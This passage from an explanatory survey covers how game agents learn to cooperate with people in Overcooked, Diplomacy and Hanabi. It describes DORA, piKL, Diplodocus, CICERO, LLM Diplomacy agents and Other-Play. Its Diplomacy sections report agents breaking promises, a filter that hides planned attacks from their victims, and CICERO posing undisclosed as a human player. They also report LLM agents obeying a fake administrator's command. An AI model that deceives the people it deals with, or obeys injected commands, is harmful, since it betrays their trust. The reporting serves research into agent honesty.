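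The clones were more erratic than a self-play partner, so an agent that trained with one also practised in more situations. The clone may have helped for this reason rather than because it was like a person. Carroll and colleagues suggested testing this possibility by training a single agent on many layouts, and *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) later reported such an experiment.

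The paper's best evidence against the possibility that unfamiliar situations caused the failures is the planner, which failed with the test clone even though no situation was new to it. Its model of its partner was wrong, and more practice in unusual situations would not have corrected that. But the planner ran in only two layouts and never played with people, and the remedy that worked was to give it an exact copy of its partner, which no one has for a real person.

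A direct test would pair people with a self-play agent, a state-augmented agent and a clone-trained agent in the same kitchens. If the state-augmented agent did as well as the clone-trained one, the human recordings would have helped only by adding variety. Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Gessler and colleagues made that comparison.

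## How was self-play kept close to human play in Diplomacy?

Researchers had tens of thousands of recorded games of the board game Diplomacy, compared with at most 17 per kitchen in Overcooked, and they trained agents with and without this data. An agent that learned entirely by self-play beat some of the world's best players at a two-player version but was only average in the full seven-player game. The same research group then penalised its agents during self-play for straying from human play, and one finished first in a tournament with people.

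### Seven players who cannot talk

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each of the seven players begins with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. In the ordinary game, players negotiate between turns. A version called no-press Diplomacy forbids messages, so players can communicate only through their moves.

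Each turn, players write an order for each of their units, then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water, or support another unit. All units are equally strong, so an attacker needs support to drive out a defender, and that support can come from another player's unit.

Suppose Italy has an army in Tyrolia, and Germany and Austria both want to remove it. Germany orders its army in Munich to support an Austrian move from Vienna to Tyrolia. If Austria orders exactly that move, two units beat one and the Italian army has to leave. If Austria attacks from Trieste instead, the German order does nothing and the attack fails. The two plans may be equally good, but Germany and Austria have to pick the same one without speaking.

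Most games between experienced players end in a draw, because players join forces to stop anyone from reaching 18 centres. In the experiments below, a player's share of a draw is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. A player with 10 centres, facing three others with 8 each, would get 100/292, or about 34%. The seven scores add up to 100%, so equally good players average 14.3%.

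### Learning from scratch

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA with no human data. The main difficulty was the number of possible moves. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ combinations to choose from. DORA therefore uses two neural networks, one to propose moves and the other to estimate each player's final score from a given position. They start with random weights and learn as follows:

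1. On each turn of a practice game, the proposal network suggests up to 50 combinations of orders for each player.
2. An algorithm calculates an approximate equilibrium for this one turn, using the second network's estimates as the payoffs.
3. The program changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in the best combinations. If a change does better against the equilibrium, it adds the new combination and recalculates.
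4. The players follow the equilibrium, with an occasional random choice.
5. Training moves the score estimates towards the equilibrium's payoffs and the proposals towards the orders that the equilibrium uses.

The two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, is zero-sum, so self-play should work. DORA played 26 games against five leading players of this version, including the one ranked first on the website webDiplomacy. It scored 87%, or 78% after the researchers subtracted the estimated luck in its own random choices.

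Even so, DORA was far from an equilibrium. When the researchers trained another agent solely to beat it, that agent won 90.5% of their games. An agent can therefore play a game better than any person and still have weaknesses that a dedicated opponent can find.

For the seven-player game, the researchers tested agents by playing one copy of an agent against six copies of another. They did not test DORA with people at this stage, but they used two agents that had learned from human games. DipNet, from *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), was trained on more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot, from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2021), adds a one-turn search to a model that imitates people. The researchers also trained a "human-start" agent by self-play, starting from networks that had learned from human games.

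| First agent | Second agent | Score of one first agent among six second agents | Score of one second agent among six first agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |

A difference in skill cannot explain the three middle rows, where the lone agent scored below 14.3% whichever agent it was. The clearest case is the two DORA runs, which used the same method and differed only in the random numbers. Skill could explain the first and last rows, where one agent scored above 14.3% among copies of the other, but the other did much worse among copies of the first.

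Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the lower scores to incompatible conventions, which separate groups of players can settle on because a move and its support must match exactly. This is plausible, but the scores would also fall if an unfamiliar opponent led DORA into positions it had never practised. Bakhtin and colleagues did not separate the two causes, although Gessler and colleagues later tried to in Overcooked.

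Starting from human play did not stop the drift. The agent that started this way scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training steps, but only 28.4% after 300,000. Its proposal network, which had learned from human play, stayed fixed during self-play. When the proposal network could change, the agent scored 20.5% after 100,000 steps, compared with 34.3% when the network was fixed. DipNet's developers had seen a similar effect in 2019, when further training by self-play made their agent stronger against self-play agents but weaker against agents that imitated people.

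### A price for leaving human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a planning method called piKL. It starts from an anchor policy, a fixed model that imitates people, which we can write as τ. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) × Q(a) − λ × Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / τ(a))

Both sums run over the possible actions a, and Q(a) is the expected score from taking action a. The first sum is the average score. The second is the KL divergence of π from τ, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. A larger λ penalizes this divergence more. At λ = 0 the agent maximizes only the score, and at very large λ it imitates people.

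This problem has an exact solution. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total, so the gain from adding probability must be the same for every action:

Q(a) − λ × ln(π(a) / τ(a)) − λ = constant

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the agent takes the probability that a person would choose the action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value.

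Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time and the second 10%, but the first is worth 1 point and the second 2 points. The actions' weights are then 0.9 × exp(1/λ) and 0.1 × exp(2/λ).

| λ | Probability of the first action | Probability of the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

At λ = 10, the agent plays almost exactly as people do. At λ = 0.25, it usually takes the better action, which people rarely take. The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 0.46.

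The penalty is much larger for adopting a rare action than for dropping one. At λ = 1, the penalty is 0.11 points for always choosing the popular action and 2.30 for always choosing the rare one. The agent can therefore stop making a mistake that people occasionally make with little penalty, but it needs a large expected gain to choose moves that people hardly ever make.

In Diplomacy, the value of an order depends on what the other six players do, so the agent has to calculate Q and π together. It simulates the turn over many rounds. In each round, every player picks a combination of orders, and the agent records how well each alternative would have done against the others' picks. The average of these results becomes Q for the next round, and the formula then gives each player's new policy. The formula includes a small adjustment that fades over the rounds.

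Every simulated player has a human anchor, so the penalty can also determine which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose two allies must choose between two plans, and each gets 1 if they choose the same plan and 0 otherwise. People choose the first plan nine times in ten. Without a penalty, it is an equilibrium for both allies to always choose the second plan. At λ = 0.25 that equilibrium disappears, and in the only remaining one both choose the first plan more than 99% of the time. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is too weak to rule out an equilibrium in which both nearly always choose the second plan.

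Jacob and colleagues tested the method on recorded human games and against other agents. At λ = 0.1, the piKL agent predicted people's orders about as accurately as the imitation model, and scored 1.4 times as much as that model when playing against six copies of it. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted people's orders better. Agents trained by self-play predicted people's orders poorly. DORA's most probable order matched the person's in only 29.1% of cases, and the human-start agent's did in 37.8%.

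Jacob and colleagues did not combine piKL with self-play training, and they tested it against recorded games and other programs, not with people. piKL's score estimates also came from a model trained on human games, so they reflected the mistakes people make later in a game.

### Allowing for different kinds of player

Using a single λ assumes that all players are equally attached to the human anchor. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* replaces the single λ with a range of values in a method called DiL-piKL, where "DiL" stands for "distributional lambda". In every round of the simulation, each player draws a λ at random from a fixed list and uses it in the formula.

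One reason to use several values of λ is that an agent does not know how strong its opponents are. A player with a high λ mostly makes the usual moves, while one with a low λ finds the best move even if it is unusual. In the two-action example, drawing λ = 10, 1 or 0.25 with equal chances gives the first action an average probability of 0.60. The agent then prepares for both kinds of player.

Another reason for using a mixture is that a fixed λ makes the probability of an action fall exponentially as its value drops, so the model almost rules out large mistakes. A mixture makes them more probable, which may fit a wider variety of people and positions. The researchers also found that the mixture worked better in practice.

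The agent can use a different λ for itself than it assumes for other players. In the experiments, the simulated players drew λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, while the agent chose its real orders with λ = 0.0001. Diplomacy scores range from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.1, an order that people give a tenth as often as another must be worth 0.23 more to become equally likely, but at λ = 0.0001 it need only be worth 0.00023 more, so the penalty hardly restricts the agent's own choices. The agent stays compatible with people mainly because it expects the other players to behave like people and looks for good replies to them.

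The exception was the first turn, when the agent used λ = 0.01 for itself and higher values for others, so that its openings would be more varied and closer to those people play.

### Self-play with the anchor in place

DiL-piKL becomes a training method when it takes the place of the equilibrium calculation in DORA's self-play:

1. The researchers train an imitation model on about 46,000 games from webDiplomacy, using only the moves of the better half of the players. This model is the anchor, and it never changes.
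2. Copies of the imitation model's networks provide the first proposals and score estimates.
3. Seven copies of the agent play one another. On each turn, DiL-piKL calculates everyone's policy from the current proposals, the current score estimates and the fixed anchor.
4. Each player acts with a randomly drawn λ, so the practice games contain both human-like and very strong moves.
5. Training updates the proposals and score estimates as in DORA, and the process repeats from step 3.

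The anchor has to stay fixed because if it were updated to the agent's latest policy, each round of training could move the agent a little further from human play without a larger penalty. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) also keeps the imitation model fixed for this reason in Hanabi.

Self-play improves score estimates. A model of human games estimates how a position will turn out if people keep playing as they usually do, blunders included. Self-play instead produces estimates for strong, human-like players. The difference matters in positions such as a stalemate line, a defensive arrangement that holds only if every unit gets the right order.

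The researchers trained two agents this way, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low. During training, Diplodocus-High drew λ from 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low drew it from 0.0001 and 0.1. Diplodocus-High's score improved as training went on, and it still predicted human moves well. DORA and an agent that started from human play but trained without a penalty did far worse on both measures.

### The tournament

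The researchers tested four agents with people: the two versions of Diplodocus, a retrained DORA, and BRBot, which learned to do as well as possible against six copies of the imitation model. BRBot is the Diplomacy counterpart of the clone-trained agent in Overcooked. Each agent played 50 games, with six people in every game. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that each game contained one agent but not which player it was. To discourage collusion, the researchers paid them by the hour regardless of results.

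The researchers ranked the four agents alongside the 39 people who played at least five games. They used Elo ratings, which account for the strength of a player's opponents and the country each player started with.

| Agent | How it learned | Rank out of 43 | Average score, with standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the human anchor | 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with the human anchor | 3 | 26% ± 4 |
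| BRBot | Practice against the imitation model | 6 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 32 | 13% ± 3 |

The person in second place averaged 25% ± 6 over 13 games. Both versions of Diplodocus averaged more than anyone who played more than two games. Two people had higher averages, but one played two games and the other played one.

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, as the researchers acknowledge. They are also too wide to show that it was better than BRBot. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6. Its 14-point lead over DORA has a standard error of 5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

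DORA's result was poor for an agent that had beaten top players at the two-player game. But the scores in each game add up to 100%, so the people in DORA's games averaged about 14.5%, only slightly more than DORA. This was a far milder failure than the near-zero scores of Hanabi agents in cross-play.

The tournament's games were also supposed to end at random, under a rule the agents had trained with, but the contractor who ran them ended roughly the first 80 too early. This makes the results a less exact measure of how the agents would do under that rule.

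Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a Diplodocus agent both as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which of the two. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak, although each expert saw different games, and only seven per agent.

Their comments on the other two agents help explain the scores. One wrote that DORA seemed to "misjudge what humans are likely to do". As Turkey, it repeatedly left itself open to a Russian attack that a person would have expected. The experts also said it attacked too many neighbours at once and did not account for players who take revenge.

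BRBot had the opposite fault. One expert described it as constantly trying to signal cooperation, often to all the other players at once. Signals sent to everyone are uninformative, and BRBot would still attack a supposed ally when it had the chance. Another expert wrote that its support orders sometimes matched what people were doing but much more often made no sense. An agent could learn to signal to everyone by training against an imitation model that responds to friendly moves without judging whether they are sincere. The 2017 negotiation bots similarly learned to repeat demands to a partner that gave in.

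### How much of the gain came from the anchor?

The tournament does not show how much the human anchor alone contributed, because Diplodocus also differed from DORA in other ways. It started from networks trained on human play, practised with a mixture of player types, and did not use DORA's method for discovering new orders, which Diplodocus's developers found unnecessary once the anchor supplied enough variety. Any of these differences could account for part of the 14 points.

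Tests against other programs show the effect of each change more clearly. The researchers had each agent play against opponents from a fixed group of eight programs. The agents in the table all have the same network design.

| Agent | Use of human games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| Human start | Starting point only | 15% |
| Human start, fixed proposals | Starting point, and all proposals in practice games | 20% |
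| BRBot | Imitation model as practice opponent | 18% |
| Diplodocus-High | Starting point, and anchor throughout | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Starting point, and anchor throughout | 29% |

Each score has a standard error of 1 point. Starting from human play made little difference, while the penalty during training was associated with a much larger gain. However, five of the eight programs in the group also planned with DiL-piKL, so the test favoured agents that expected opponents of that kind. The tournament with people did not include an agent that started from human play and then trained without the penalty.

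Another test shows that the anchor had to be present during training. When networks trained purely by imitation used DiL-piKL only to choose moves, they did almost no better than with search without a penalty. With networks trained by self-play under the penalty, the same planning method greatly improved the score. The gain therefore depended on both the human data and a long period of self-play.

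The researchers did not test a non-human anchor. Any sensible fixed policy might make training steadier by keeping the agent away from absurd moves. But an anchor taken from one of the DORA runs would tie the agent to that run's habits, and the two DORA runs could not play well with each other. Basing the anchor on human play therefore probably mattered, at least for choosing among equally good ways to cooperate.

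DORA is also a weak test of training without human data, because it used plain self-play and none of the methods designed for playing with strangers, such as Other-Play or practice with a varied population of partners. Its middling result with people is therefore evidence against plain self-play in a seven-player game, but it is little evidence about those methods. When the Diplodocus researchers published their results in 2022, nobody had shown that such methods could compete with people in a cooperative game of this size.

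## What did CICERO learn from people, and how well did it cooperate?

The research group behind Diplodocus also built CICERO, which plays the ordinary game of Diplomacy, including its private negotiations in English. In an online league in 2022, CICERO averaged about twice the score of its human opponents. It learned to write messages entirely from human text, and self-play improved its judgement of positions and orders. Later tests suggest that its success came more from strategy than from skill at persuading people.

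### Which parts came from people

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes CICERO, an agent made of many separately trained models. The website webDiplomacy supplied 125,261 recorded games, and 40,408 of them included messages, with about 12.9 million messages in all. The table shows what each main part learned from.

| Part | What it does | What it learned from |
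|---|---|---|
| Dialogue model | Writes messages | Internet text, then 12.9 million human messages |
| Intent models | Connect messages with the orders they are about | Human games |
| Anchor policy | Predicts players' orders from the board and the conversation | Human games |
| Message filters | Reject bad drafts | Human messages and deliberately spoiled ones, plus handwritten rules |
| Message scheduler | Decides whether to write to a player | Human games, plus handwritten rules |
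| Proposal network | Suggests orders without seeing messages | Human games, then self-play |
| Value function | Estimates each player's final score from a position | Human games, then self-play |

Expert players also wrote sample opening messages for the dialogue model to match in style. The model learned from messages labelled with the sender's rating, and during play CICERO always prompts it for messages typical of the top group. The best 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so the researchers added rules that make CICERO write more often than the scheduler alone would.

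### Giving the dialogue model a plan

To go beyond imitation, the researchers wanted to control what each message was about. They trained the dialogue model to write a message when given the board, the conversation and an intent, which they defined as a set of orders for the sender and the recipient.

The recorded games contain messages but no intents. The orders that players finally gave are a poor substitute, because a player may have lied or changed plans after sending the message. The researchers therefore worked out the intents in three steps:

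1. They trained a model to predict orders from the board and the conversation. They left out the 5% of turns in which a player had most probably lied, judging by how likely the next turn was to begin with a message such as "you lied to me last turn".
2. For each recorded message, they showed this model the conversation up to that point and added an invented line from each player: "I've entered those orders."
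3. They used the orders that the model then predicted as the message's intent.

On 194 messages the researchers labelled by hand, the predictions included the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

Intents also improved the messages. Two expert players from the research team rated messages for 126 situations without knowing which model had written them. With intents, 93% of messages fitted the agent's plan, compared with 83% without them. The experts rated 37% of messages with intents better than an average person's, compared with 29% without them.

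Reward never changed CICERO's dialogue model. Self-play improved the choice of orders, and the orders determined what the messages were about, but the model learned its wording only from people, so reward could not make its messages drift from English the way it did with the 2017 bots. Lazaridou and colleagues' best speaker avoided drift in the same way.

Some drift can still happen within a game. The dialogue model reads its own earlier messages, so a few short or incoherent ones make similar ones more likely. Handwritten rules therefore block exact repeats within a turn. They also block messages under 20 characters that open a conversation or follow another short message.

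With this approach, self-play can improve the plans CICERO proposes but cannot teach it new ways to negotiate, such as a better way to win someone's trust. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO considers dialogue only in terms of the current turn's orders and does not model how a message will affect a relationship later in the game. CICERO also cannot use an intent to make the dialogue model ask a question, explain a decision or reveal a secret at a useful moment.

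### Self-play without conversation

The researchers left messages out of self-play because simulating millions of conversations would have taken a huge amount of computation. But allies in ordinary Diplomacy agree on their orders in private, and a position may be worth much more to players who can do this. Diplodocus had a separate human anchor for each player, which treats players as if they chose their orders independently.

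The researchers' solution, CoShar piKL (short for "correlated and shared"), relies on the fact that recorded orders already show the effects of conversation. If Germany supports an Austrian attack, Austria usually makes that attack. A model that predicts all seven players' orders together can learn this pattern without reading a message. CoShar piKL uses such a model as a single anchor for everyone:

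π(a) = τ(a) × exp(Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) / λ) / Z

Here a is a complete set of orders for all players, and τ(a) is the probability that people would give those orders together. Qᵢ(aᵢ) is player i's expected score from its own orders, and the sum is over all players. λ and Z mean the same as in ordinary piKL.

Suppose Germany can support an Austrian attack from either Vienna or Trieste, and that in recorded games such allies always choose the same plan, picking each one half the time. Separate anchors record only that each player chooses each plan half the time, so the simulated allies would choose different plans half the time. The shared anchor gives those mismatches a probability of zero, and the formula keeps it at zero. Self-play with separate anchors therefore underrates positions in which two allies could attack together.

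The full calculation is impossible in Diplomacy because if each of the seven players has 35 options, there are about 64 billion combinations. Training instead samples combinations as though players chose independently, then gives more weight to those that people would be likely to play together. After each batch of practice turns, the proposal network is moved a small step towards the result. The value function learns the scores this kind of play leads to, and the anchor never changes.

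The researchers tested the value function by giving it to one agent that played against six models imitating coordinated human play. The agent averaged 55%, compared with 47% when its value function came from self-play with separate anchors and about 45% when it came from imitation. As one would expect, the advantage did not hold against programs that choose their orders independently, where the new value function scored 22% and the one with separate anchors scored 26%.

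### One message, from plan to filter

In one example from the CICERO paper, CICERO plays England. It has suggested that England and France both move into the English Channel, so that they block each other. France refuses because it needs to move to the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. CICERO then prepares its reply:

1. It lists 35 possible combinations of orders for each player and uses the anchor policy to estimate how likely each is, given the conversation. France's announced move should now be among the most likely.
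2. It runs piKL with several anchor strengths for England and France alone, while the proposal network fills in the other players' orders. It repeats this with each of the other players, since France cannot react to what England has privately agreed with Germany.
3. It combines these predictions and chooses its own orders, which here include a move from London to the North Sea. It looks for the highest expected score, with a small preference for orders that fit its conversations.
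4. It chooses orders for France that France is reasonably likely to play and that a person might plausibly discuss. Among those, it takes the orders that would help England most.
5. The dialogue model receives both sets of orders and writes, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

Each draft then goes through several filters. Sixteen classifiers check for nonsense, such as the wrong country or an impossible move, and in the league they rejected 53% of drafts. Another filter rejects a draft if it would lower the probability that a model of human play assigns to CICERO's planned orders. In a test on 1,013 messages, only 20 contradicted the plan, and this filter caught 65% of them.

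A third filter compares the expected effects of eight drafts on the recipient's orders. If the effects differ enough, CICERO discards the three worst drafts, which makes CICERO less likely to warn a neighbour about an attack. The filter selects messages by their strategic value, but it doesn't retrain the model that writes them.

CICERO replans whenever it sends or receives a message. In another example, it plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, CICERO predicts an English withdrawal with 85% probability and starts to move its armies away from the coast. If England refuses, it predicts an English attack with about 90% probability and keeps the armies there. If England accepts but demands that France also leave Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because the full deal would leave it too exposed.

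Planning with piKL also reduces a weakness of imitation. In one position, the model trained to imitate people gave a 94% probability to England moving an army to Norway. Russia then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", although England had agreed to nothing, and the model gave an 85% probability to a move to Belgium. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the model predicted the move as if England had agreed to it. piKL makes this trick much less effective because it also takes into account whether the move would benefit England.

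### Results with people

CICERO played 40 games against 82 different people in a webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes to negotiate each turn. Its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. A higher score for CICERO lowers its opponents' average, so it is fairer to compare CICERO's score with an equal share, 14.3%. CICERO scored 1.8 times that.

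Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Among the 19 who played at least five, it came second to a person whose average score was 35% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

The league's players did not know when they were playing against an AI. The website told users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI agents, but the researchers revealed CICERO's presence only after the experiment. They wanted to see whether it could pass as a person, and they expected players to treat a known AI differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, several players had tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it. During the league, nobody wrote in a game that they suspected an AI, though one player mentioned a suspicion afterwards. The result therefore shows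 how people cooperate with a partner they believe is human.

The researchers also measured cooperation by counting how often one player supported another's move and that move took place. They compared CICERO's actual orders with those it would have given before any conversation that turn, and with the orders of Diplodocus-High, which cannot read messages.

| Whose orders | Matched support moves per game |
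|---|---|
| CICERO | 2.60 |
| CICERO before the turn's conversation | 2.08 |
| Diplodocus-High | 1.58 |
| Human players in the same games | 3.51 |

Conversation raised CICERO's matched supports by about a quarter, but people still had about a third more than CICERO. The comparison probably favours CICERO over Diplodocus-High, because the other players had talked to CICERO before choosing their orders.

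The league used only the complete agent, so no game with people shows how CICERO plays without the human anchor. The researchers say it would be impractical to run many more tests with people. They removed parts of CICERO only in simulations, and all of those versions kept the anchor. The best evidence for the anchor from games with people is still Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA in the game without messages, although those two agents also differed in other ways.

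### Was it strategy or communication?

CICERO's success could have come from good negotiation, or from good orders and merely acceptable messages. The researchers' simulations show that both negotiation and orders mattered, but also that simulated partners can be misleading. Each version of CICERO in the table played alone against six copies of another agent. A dash marks a test the researchers did not run.

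| Version of CICERO | Against six imitation agents | Against six full CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Writes no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Value function from human games only | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| No intents and no filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| No nonsense filters | 35.8% | – |

Against imitation agents, the number of messages mattered far more than their content. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages usually treat each other well, so the imitation agents cooperated with anyone who wrote to them often. If the researchers had trained the dialogue model for reward against these agents, it would probably have learned to flood them with messages. CICERO was much harder to influence this way. Against six copies of CICERO, an agent scored about 4 points lower without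 messages and about 6 points lower without self-play. The standard errors were about 1 point, so the difference between these two drops could be due to chance.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much communication matters. They first ran 180 games between copies of CICERO, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. In some games these three wrote normally, in others they could send only messages about moves, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games. The best kind of communication added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

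So the content of the messages made no detectable difference among copies of CICERO. In the earlier simulation, an agent did worse without messages, but it also ignored what the others wrote to it, so the two results don't quite contradict each other.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with people who knew that some of the players were computers. Each game had two to four people, with copies of CICERO in the other places, and turns lasted ten minutes. CICERO won 20 of the games, which the researchers take as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But it held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games even if every player had been equally good. It is better to compare people and CICERO playing the same country. CICERO finished with more supply centres on average for all seven countries, though for Italy the averages were close, at 4.1 and 3.9.

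To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiating. They counted a suggestion as successful if the other player adopted a move that had not been in their plan. A program identified the suggestions in the messages, and 81% of the cases it labeled as successful persuasion were correct.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with CICERO |
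|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| CICERO | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as CICERO at changing another person's mind. This is the best evidence that CICERO negotiates less well than people, but it has two weaknesses. The players knew they might be dealing with a computer, so they may have rejected suggestions they would have accepted from a person. CICERO also proposes orders that it already expects the recipient to consider, and a suggestion that matches the person's original plan does not count as persuasion under this measure.

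Players also found it harder to make plans with CICERO than with other players. In a survey with 42 responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for other players.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify CICERO, but the F-score they cite is weak evidence that players could tell bots from people. An F-score combines the share of bots that players found with the share of their accusations that were correct, and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, so players became better at finding the bots. But about two thirds of each person's opponents were bots, so a player who called everyone a bot would also score about 0.8.

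### Was CICERO honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful" to its speaking partners, while the Washington Post, as quoted by Wongkamjan and colleagues, called the model "adept at negotiation and trickery". CICERO's design supports parts of both descriptions.

CICERO bases its messages on the orders it intends to give, rather than on a separate plan meant to deceive other players. The researchers chose this design partly because it makes coordination easier.

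But CICERO's messages can still mislead people in at least three ways. CICERO may promise a move, recalculate after a message from another player, and then make a different one. The dialogue model may write a message that contradicts CICERO's intent, and the filters miss some of these errors. The value filter also tends to remove messages that would reveal a planned attack, so the victim may receive only friendly messages. This filtering is deliberate, and whether it is deceptive depends on whether concealing a plan counts as deception.

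Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments in games between CICERO and people, where a player agreed to a move and did not make it. CICERO broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people. People did so in 1.2% of their messages to CICERO and 1.5% of their messages to each other. These rates are low because most messages contain no commitment. They are also uncertain because only about half of the cases flagged by the detection program were real. The program checked only specific moves, so it missed false promises of alliance.

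People nevertheless suspected CICERO more. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are weak evidence about its honesty, because people were poor judges of lies. When they suspected one another's messages, the sender had marked the message as a lie in only five cases. People also lied more to CICERO, marking 273 of their messages to it as lies (about 5%) and 45 of their messages to other people (about 2%).

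The available counts support the claim that CICERO broke its word less often than people did, but they don't show that it was always honest or measure how often it misled people by leaving something out.

### Language-model agents since CICERO

CICERO needed a dialogue model trained on Diplomacy messages, but more recent language models can negotiate and give orders without such training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the board in text so that any language model can play. They tested 13 models, each playing France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest.

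These agents often failed to do what they had promised. The researchers used one language model to find promises in the messages and check them against the next orders. In eight games for each of four models, the average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. The models broke promises of support most often (66% to 76% of the time) and promises to stay out of each other's way least often (10% to 30%).

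We cannot compare these figures with CICERO's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises. They also don't prove that the models meant to betray anyone, because the check counted a failure to act as a broken promise and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Support orders are among the hardest to write correctly, so invalid orders may explain some of the betrayals.

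The partners were also easy to manipulate. In a separate test, one model had to improve its relations with six hostile players, all controlled by the model Mistral-Small. Lies worked 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command that the recipient "must follow" worked 31% of the time. A person would probably ignore such a command.

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) report that a language model trained further on Diplomacy outperformed CICERO with only 1.5% as much training data. The model learned to choose orders that approximate an equilibrium, so the result is evidence of strategic strength but offers little evidence about negotiation. Duffy and colleagues included no human players in their games and left tests with people to future work. Their results show that language models can now play the full game without learning from Diplomacy records, but not whether people would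 find them good allies.

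## Can agents learn to cooperate with people without human data?

DORA, trained by plain self-play, was only a middling Diplomacy player among people, but other methods that use no records of human play are designed to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. Some stop an agent from making arbitrary choices that a stranger could not guess, some train it with many different simulated partners, and some vary the game during training. In Overcooked, agents trained in these ways now cooperate well with people, and in one experiment they did better than an agent trained with a model of human players. The methods work less well as the number of possible conventions grows, and none could teach an agent English.

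### Other-Play and the lever game

Hu and colleagues explain their method, Other-Play, with a second version of the ten-lever game. Nine levers still give 1 point if both players pull the same one, but the tenth now gives only 0.9.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that score 1, because two copies of an agent can always agree on it. But two agents from separate training runs pick the same lever only about one time in nine, so they average 0.11. They would do far better with the lever that scores 0.9, because it is the only one that a stranger can single out from the rules.

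Other-Play finds this lever by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of the game's situations and actions that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. If φ is a symmetry and φ(π) is the policy π with its labels changed accordingly, the two training objectives are:

- self-play: choose π to maximise J(π, π)
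- Other-Play: choose π to maximise the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all symmetries φ

The program randomly relabels the levers for each player at the start of every training game, so one copy's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" then matches its copy only one time in nine and averages 0.11, while an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever gets 0.9 every time. Hu and colleagues prove that if two designers must choose a training method without consulting each other, and the game has no shared labels, neither can gain by switching away from Other-Play when the other uses it.

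In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player. A code in which "red" means "play your newest card" then fails, because the partner may see the red hint as a blue one. But Other-Play does not discourage a code in which any colour hint means "play your newest card", because that code treats all colours alike. This may be one reason why people found the Other-Play agent hard to understand. In preliminary tests, Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents still scored higher with people than self-play agents did.

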